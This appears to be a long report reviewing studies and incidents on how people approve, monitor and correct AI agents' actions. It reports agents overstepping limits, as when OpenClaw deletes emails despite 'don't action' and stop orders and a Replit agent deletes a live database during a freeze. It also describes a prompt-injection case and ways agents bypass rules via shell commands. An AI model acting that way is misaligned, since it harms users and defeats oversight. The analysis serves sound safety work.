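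Choosing "ask" was reasonable for some categories. A rule against all spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted as well as an unwanted lounge pass. But both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They set a general rule without knowing what the assistant would later propose.

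This group approved more of the overreach it was asked about (67%, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything), and the reason is less clear. Selection could explain part of the gap, since people who wrote "never" no longer received the prompts they would have refused. It can't explain the whole result, because the group blocked less overreach even counting its automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

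Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the original random assignment. Those with their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who saw every action. The comparison with the model's group is weaker and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple tests. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

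### Prompts that explain how an action came about

Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't contain the information that would justify a refusal. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person could approve the request without realising that it breaks the user's own rule.

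In one experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
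| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's limits, then stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It linked each statement to the recorded events behind it and left the user to decide whether the action broke those limits.

People refused more harmless actions as the prompts became more detailed, so part of the improvement came from greater suspicion. But they also got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, with sensitivity on the signal detection scale rising from about 1.3 to about 1.8. With the values in the worked example, the best prompt would save about 1.2 minutes more than the shortest at the point of greatest doubt, but would take 17 seconds longer to read.

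Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. The benefit of organising them is uncertain, because the 95% interval for that comparison runs from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about four points more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 actions with either the organised version or the log.

To produce these prompts, software has to track which files came from which sources, and the same software can act as a monitor. Hossain and colleagues tested it without people on 120 harmful and 120 harmless cases. It flagged 107 of the harmful cases and reported insufficient evidence for another six. It flagged five of the harmless cases and reported insufficient evidence for two. Blocking all of these would stop 94% of the harmful actions and 6% of the harmless ones. Volunteers who read the software's best prompts refused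 76% of harmful actions and 14% of harmless ones. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to ask people about actions the software has already identified as violations.

People's time is better used on cases where the monitor is unsure. When the researchers removed some of the records, blocking all of these cases cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed to 76.7%. They suggest sending such cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing, but haven't tested how well people would answer.

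### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in another

Anthropic's 13.6% and Yan's 59.6% can both be right because the two groups were doing very different jobs. The volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt are a third group to compare.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised prompts | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What people read | A command | A plain-language description | A short description |
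| What people were doing | Coding | Supervising an assistant | Reviewing an agent's actions |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

The rarity of harm may explain much of the gap. If rarity had as large an effect on the signal detection scale as in the luggage-search experiment described earlier, Yan's 59.6% would fall to about 24%. This is only an illustration, because no experiment with agents has varied the share of harmful prompts while changing nothing else.

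The difference in wording probably matters too. Yan's participants could tell from "Read your private messages" what they were approving, whereas a developer has to work out what a command does. Hossain and colleagues showed that better information raises the catch rate, but they didn't compare commands with plain descriptions of the same actions.

Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do, which each prompt interrupted, while Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions. Earlier research on interruptions suggests that this would make a large difference, but none of the three studies tested it. Session length is the only explanation whose effect can be limited using existing figures. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands at the start, so long sessions account for little of the gap.

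Anthropic's conditions are more realistic than Yan's for a developer who uses a coding agent every day, except that the stakes were low. A person planning a trip with an assistant would see prompts more like Yan's, but probably far fewer bad ones. Yan's catch rate may therefore be higher than it would be in everyday use, even among the people the study was meant to represent.

### Checking code that looks finished

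An organisation that stops asking people to approve individual actions may rely on them to check the finished work instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each person used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code; in two, it made a mistake that the study's automated checks detected; and in two, it made a mistake that passed the checks. The instructions warned people that the checks covered only basic functions.

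People fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that they hadn't simply skipped the checking.

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake from that evidence | 30 |
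| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two mistakes in different ways. The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

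People rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the mistake. A user may therefore sincerely report having checked an agent's work carefully and still have missed a serious fault. The time people spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the mistake. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of that difference may be the time the repair took.

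Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average applies to these particular mistakes and is not a general catch rate for code review.

Results improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people had seen how their first solutions turned out. They didn't check more often, but more of them recognised the mistake. Feedback is a plausible cause, and an organisation could give similar feedback by telling people which planted faults they had missed. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

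The effect of seeing the agent fail did not last as long. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after one with a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 mistakes. When one successful task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a warning that the agent has made a mistake may keep people alert only very briefly.

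### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

Better displays of an agent's work might help people find its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps beside screenshots of the pages it visits.

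In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and supervised it while it worked. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes with tuna, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants found the list of steps too long and repetitive.

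The second study replaced the long list with three kinds of summary, and people judged whether the agent's finished answer was correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a written summary that linked its claims to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family didn't live in the state.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
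|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Written summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this judgment, because a sequence of steps can be sensible even when one of them is carried out badly. People learned from the list of assumptions about choices they hadn't known the agent had made. However, each display came with different questions, so some of the gap between displays may be due to how hard the questions were.

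The third study was a fairer test. It compared the original display with a new one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. According to the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the difference came from two fewer mistaken rejections of right answers with the new one.

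The new display did save time for people who caught a wrong answer, who took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of seven rather than 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green ticks beside each requirement may have contributed. The ticks followed the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

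Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. In *HANSEL*, they gave 14 people working copies of the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's search filters still in place and the relevant text highlighted. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds when they had only source links and a log. Participants corrected the agent's wrong answers 68% of the time with the copies and 61% with the links and log, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven.

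These studies are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but faster checking is useful only if people don't check less because they feel more confident. An organisation would be mistaken to judge a new approval screen by how much its users like it.

### Checking during the task or at the end

The timing of a check affects how much work a mistake wastes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at several points during it. Its method assumes that one mistake makes everything after it wrong. For each step, it compares the time a check would take now with the expected time needed later to find the first mistake and redo the steps that followed. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

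The researchers tried the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake came early, made a negligible difference when it came in the middle, and slightly lengthened the task when it came late. Most people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

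The agent in this study was unreliable by design. Each step was assumed to succeed between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so about two runs in three would contain a mistake, and six of each person's seven trials had a planted one. A more accurate agent would justify fewer checks. The experiment also measured time rather than harm, and it assumed that the agent could redo any faulty step. It therefore supports an early check on whether the agent has understood the task, such as approval of its plan, but it doesn't show that people would refuse a dangerous action if the agent asked them to approve it.

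## Records from agents in everyday use

The people in those experiments had to answer every prompt they saw. In everyday work, users can write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, tell the agent not to ask again, or switch the checks off. Usage records show how often people do these things but rarely show which actions were harmful, so they are a better guide to how much checking takes place than to how much harm it stops.

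### Approved actions and rejected plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%, which means the share refused fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Auto mode also became available in between, and the people who kept using manual approval may differ from those who switched. Standing rules should have lowered the acceptance rate, because people mostly write them for commands they would have approved, so the remaining prompts are for less routine commands.

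Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, 13 times the rate at which they rejected single actions. This may be because people find it easier to tell whether a plan matches what they wanted than to judge a command. If so, an organisation should ask its staff to review plans and leave most commands to a monitor.

But plans may need changing more often. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is reason enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of decisions and a typical plan contained 16 independent ones, they would reject about 39% of plans without reading them any more carefully than they read prompts. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started, and users can do it just to ask for a revision.

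Even if that accounts for the whole gap, asking about plans is probably a better use of people's time. Users answer about 33 action prompts for each refusal but fewer than three plans for each rejection, so even if a plan took ten times as long to read as an action prompt, reviewing plans would still produce more corrections per minute. The figures don't show how many of those corrections prevented harm and how many changed a design the user merely disliked.

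### What developers correct

Most complaints that developers make to their agents also concern intent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%. About nine in ten caused the developer extra work or a loss of trust, but no irreversible damage.

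A question could have prevented some of the misreadings. In 44% of them, the request had left out an important detail. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages. Such gaps account for about 12% of all the episodes. Broken instructions are three times as common, and a question wouldn't help with those because the developer had already given the answer. A monitor that checks each action against the developer's stated limits could block some of them. (Some of the broken instructions were requests to stop asking for confirmation.)

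Tang and colleagues counted only objections in the chat, so their figures leave out damage that nobody noticed and mistakes that developers fixed without comment.

The evidence on how often agents ask questions is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), and only 11% of pauses were to get approval for an action.

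Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found the opposite balance in logs that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The two studies cover different people and periods, and they may not count pauses the same way. But if *SWE-chat* is closer to ordinary use, users have to notice most misunderstandings themselves, usually after the agent has done the work.

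### Rules and settings that avoid prompts

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. About half of users had a rule that could let nearly anything through if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of only those with rules.

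62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, counted the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| What the file allows without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Any use of "find", a search command that can also run other commands | 29.0% |
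| Deletion of any file | 22.2% |
| Any use of "curl", which downloads and uploads data | 21.3% |
| Any push of code to a shared server | 19.7% |
| Any Python program | 14.5% |
| Any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. The share that allows any Python program is much lower than expected from Anthropic's figures, perhaps because each file UpGuard counted covers a single project and one user may have many projects.

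Approval prompts lead people to create broad rules. UpGuard explains that Claude Code offers to add a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the rule has to cover more than the exact commands the user has seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for changing one word in one file. The prompt shows a dense shell script and an option never to ask again about that editing command. A user who picks that option to dismiss the prompt also approves future edits that nobody has seen.

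Trębacz and colleagues describe similar behaviour among Codex users, who respond to frequent prompts by turning on full access, writing loose rules or approving commands they don't understand. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

Frequent approval prompts can therefore lead to less oversight than occasional ones. If harmful actions occur at the same rate in every session and a quarter of sessions have no checks, people can stop at most 75% of those actions, even if they refuse every one in the other sessions. Auto mode stopped 83% of real cases of overreach in Anthropic's test. An imperfect monitor that people leave on can protect them better than perfect human review that they avoid in a quarter of sessions.

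This calculation may overstate the benefit of auto mode. Auto mode was probably already available when Anthropic measured how many sessions started without checks, so some of those users had chosen not to use it and might turn it off as well. Others may have been working in disposable environments where the agent could do little damage.

### Three decisions in 10,000 actions

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, described earlier, auto-review handled 720 requests and refused seven, and only three decisions reached the user. At one minute per prompt, a person answering all 720 requests would have spent 12 hours instead of three minutes.

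The snapshot doesn't show whether those three were the right ones to ask about. In a separate test by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of the 720 even if users would have approved them all, so all seven refusals may have been mistakes. But if few or none of the requests were harmful, manual approval would have added 12 hours of work for almost no protection.

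An organisation could also require human approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic had its Claude model assess 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A system that asked about all of those would send people 80 approval requests for every 10,000 actions. That is far more than three, but a ninth of the 720 that manual approval would have required in OpenAI's snapshot. The two companies' figures come from different kinds of agent, so the comparison is only rough.

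The share of sessions with a block does not by itself show that a monitor is useful, because some blocks may be mistaken. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode refused an action in about 10% of sessions at the technology company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session in which the monitor reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. To know whether the refusals were useful, Gusto would have to check what the agent was trying to do in those sessions.

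### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean they supervise more closely overall. A user who is asked to approve every step can refuse one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

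Interrupting also works better against some problems than others. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users have time to notice and stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but a single command can delete a folder before anyone has read the command. There may also be nobody watching. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once, and about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m.

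In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found little sign that they make up for greater autonomy with other checks. Of the respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Those who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The survey can't show whether autonomy makes people less careful or whether less careful people choose it.

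### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

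These are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose 12 in every 10,000 sessions in each mode involve serious harm, and the safety system flags all of them. If it flags a total of 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions per 10,000, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. The system could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it treats a blocked attempt as suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so the comparison could also be biased against auto mode.

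Users also chose their own mode. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for serious damage, regardless of which mode is safer. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session.

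The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. It is better evidence that manual approval fails in practice, because a person or a standing rule must have allowed the harmful actions in the manual sessions. To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic could randomly assign users to a mode and examine a random sample of sessions from each group, whether or not the safety system had flagged them.

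### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* starts with a collection of 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub pages where users report faults. Of these, 158 were cases of confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrations of an attack, and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them (about three-quarters), the user had let actions run without a prompt. Better wording would not have helped in these cases, though fewer prompts might have kept some users from turning them off. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do. Six reports involved both problems.

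Automated protections failed even more often. Weaknesses in rules, command filters and sandboxes contributed to 147 reports. In 77 of these, a rule covered only the agent's built-in tools, so the agent could get around it with a shell command, such as one that displayed a file the rule had stopped it from opening. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. An organisation that replaces prompts with simple rules may therefore still have an unreliable check.

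Strict rules can also lead people to turn off protections. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The damage was permanent in 40% of all cases of harm or demonstrated attack where its permanence was known.

The reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage, because a user who refuses a bad command has nothing to report. They also end before auto mode and Auto-review were in wide use, so they mostly describe the failures of older protections.

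### How developers decide what to approve

Developers say they pay closer attention to requests that seem riskier. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time.

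Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A company therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read approval prompts closely.

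Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to help much either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and tire of more prompts. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

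These survey answers are volunteers' self-reports, and the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment suggest that people catch far fewer dangerous actions than the answers imply. The surveys are more useful for showing where people think their attention is needed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

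The engineers Vorwerck interviewed had made similar choices. The Nuro engineer checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. These people dislike routine prompts, but they chose to keep a few decisions that affect colleagues or live systems. Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, so their experiences don't show how well such arrangements work in general.

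Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. One interviewee stopped caring about prompts after seeing many similar ones, and another approved them in a rush to finish work. It would be safer to offer standing rules outside the task, with examples of everything each rule would allow, than in a prompt the user wants to dismiss.

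Refusals can be just as unclear. One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The user couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, a user could forbid the agent from doing anything that needs their password, instead of only stopping it from opening one password file.

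## Incidents in which approval failed or a block held

A detailed account of one incident can show how a harmful action got through and where a block or a better question would have changed the outcome, but not how often such failures happen. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Calculating a rate from that count would require knowing how many actions agents took.

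The best-documented case predates today's agents, and the person who made the mistake was also the one who approved it.

### One order and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake, and the firm lost $48 million. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm almost £62 million in total. Their *Final Notices* (both 2024) record the sequence of events almost to the second.

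The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order form accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the size, but a data feed was down, so the field the trader looked at multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price. It displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

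The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. An order of the intended size would have been under both soft limits on value, so the length of the list was a sign of trouble. The only warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it showed no figure because of the missing data.

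The hard blocks cancelled every share order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A second window showed that 291 orders were left, worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Check | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List of 711 warnings | Trader | Overrode all the soft ones |
| Hard limits on each share order | Software | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Trader | Approved $196 billion |
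| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Software | Blocked seven orders worth $7 billion |
| Limits that applied during trading | Software | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Live monitoring | Two teams | Stopped nothing |
| Separate display of the firm's risk | Trader | Noticed the error and cancelled the rest |

Only software had stopped any part of the basket before the trader noticed the mistake. It didn't stop the rest because its hard limits applied to each share order, not to the basket as a whole. The FCA found that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a $4 billion limit of this kind since 2013, and the London firm added the same limit 11 days after the error.

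A block would have caught this error with little risk of stopping ordinary work, because the intended order was about a seventieth of the $4 billion limit and the mistaken one was 111 times the limit. Assuming, as a guess, that a mistaken block would have cost the firm $48,000, blocking was the better choice if more than about one in 1,000 orders over the limit were errors as expensive as this one.

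It is harder to say whether a better prompt would have worked. The list of 711 warnings was badly designed, but the second window was short and gave the figure that mattered, and the trader approved it anyway. The trader had already seen a number that seemed to confirm the order. A more reliable prompt would have made the trader type the order's intended value in dollars and compared it with the basket's actual value. The trader would have typed 58 million, and the software would have found that the basket was worth $196 billion. The branch-deletion prompt suggested earlier works the same way.

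The trader found the mistake 11 minutes after the first warning, while using a different system to check a colleague's entry. That system should have shown that the firm held a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and it was growing quickly. Cancelling took another three minutes and several attempts.

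The two monitoring teams did worse. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Meanwhile, it called other desks to find out why the market was falling. The other team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled.

The trading software helped limit the loss to $48 million by spreading each order over the day. Less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached it had sold by the time the trader stopped it.

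The notices also show how hard limits weaken. One control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. A hard limit is also really a soft stop if the people it is meant to restrain can change it. In another system, traders changed a maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

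### Three approvals of the same mistake

Citigroup's banking arm, Citibank, had made another expensive error in August 2020, and three reviewers approved this one. The facts come from *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

Citibank handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders some interest and move the principal, about $894 million, into an internal account. But it also sent the lenders the principal, three years before it was due.

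Under the bank's "six-eye" procedure, one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. The software sent money out of the bank by default. To keep the principal at the bank, the person entering the payment had to name the internal account in three fields, but all three people believed that one field was enough. The two reviewers approved the entry because it matched what they mistakenly thought was correct.

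The software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave, the warning would have been just as true of a correct payment.

If three reviewers each miss one mistake in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in 1,000. Here the misses had a common cause, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. An organisation that requires two developers to approve an agent's riskiest commands would have the same problem if neither knew what a particular option did.

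A simple block could have prevented the transfer. Revlon had sent Citibank the interest money that afternoon, so a rule against sending out more than the borrower had just supplied would have stopped the principal, without anyone having to understand the three fields. A prompt showing the total about to leave the bank might also have worked, because the reviewers knew that the principal was supposed to stay.

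Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders' managers refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it. The appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, but a mistake that takes more than two years to reverse may still be very expensive.

### An agent told to wait for approval

In both bank cases, the software at least stopped and waited for an answer. Many people who use AI agents rely on telling the agent to ask first, which is a weaker safeguard.

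In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she shut it down.

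Yue thought the cause was compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent replaces earlier material with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believed her instruction disappeared in the process. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But she wasn't certain, because she had also been removing standing instructions telling the agent to "be proactive" and thought she might have missed one.

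Under either explanation, the weakness was that Yue's requirement for confirmation existed only as text that the model had to retain and follow. With an enforced confirmation, software outside the model holds the delete command until a person answers, so compaction can't remove the step and a conflicting instruction can't outweigh it. Yan cites this incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to make the same distinction. When Yue complained, the agent replied that it had saved to its memory a "hard rule" that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. That rule may be less likely to get lost, but it is still an instruction that the model has to follow.

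Yue's weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence that the safeguard would hold, because an instruction can work every time in short sessions and fail in the first long one. An enforced gate is easier to test, since someone can tell the agent to delete something and see whether the software stops it.

In this case a block would have been better than a prompt. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed permission only to read her inbox, and blocking every deletion would have lost nothing useful (B was zero in the loss formula). Asking about every deletion could have produced hundreds of prompts. Like Citigroup's limits on single share orders, a limit on how many emails one command could delete wouldn't have been enough, because the agent planned to keep looping until it had cleared all the old emails.

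Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also instructions, whereas a stop control needs to act on the software that runs the agent and work from wherever the user is. Even that control may come too late when an agent deletes data quickly, so the check has to come before the command runs. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that a coding agent erased a company's data in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second.

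### Repeated warnings and a shared database

A case from July 2025 shows that repeating an instruction doesn't enforce it. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". By SaaStr's account, it also kept changing the code during a freeze, despite 11 warnings in capital letters.

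The agent could reach the live data because Replit at the time used one database for preview, testing and the finished app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. Lemkin hadn't realised this, so if the agent had asked to reset "the database" during development, he could reasonably have assumed that it meant a test copy and might have given the wrong answer even after careful thought.

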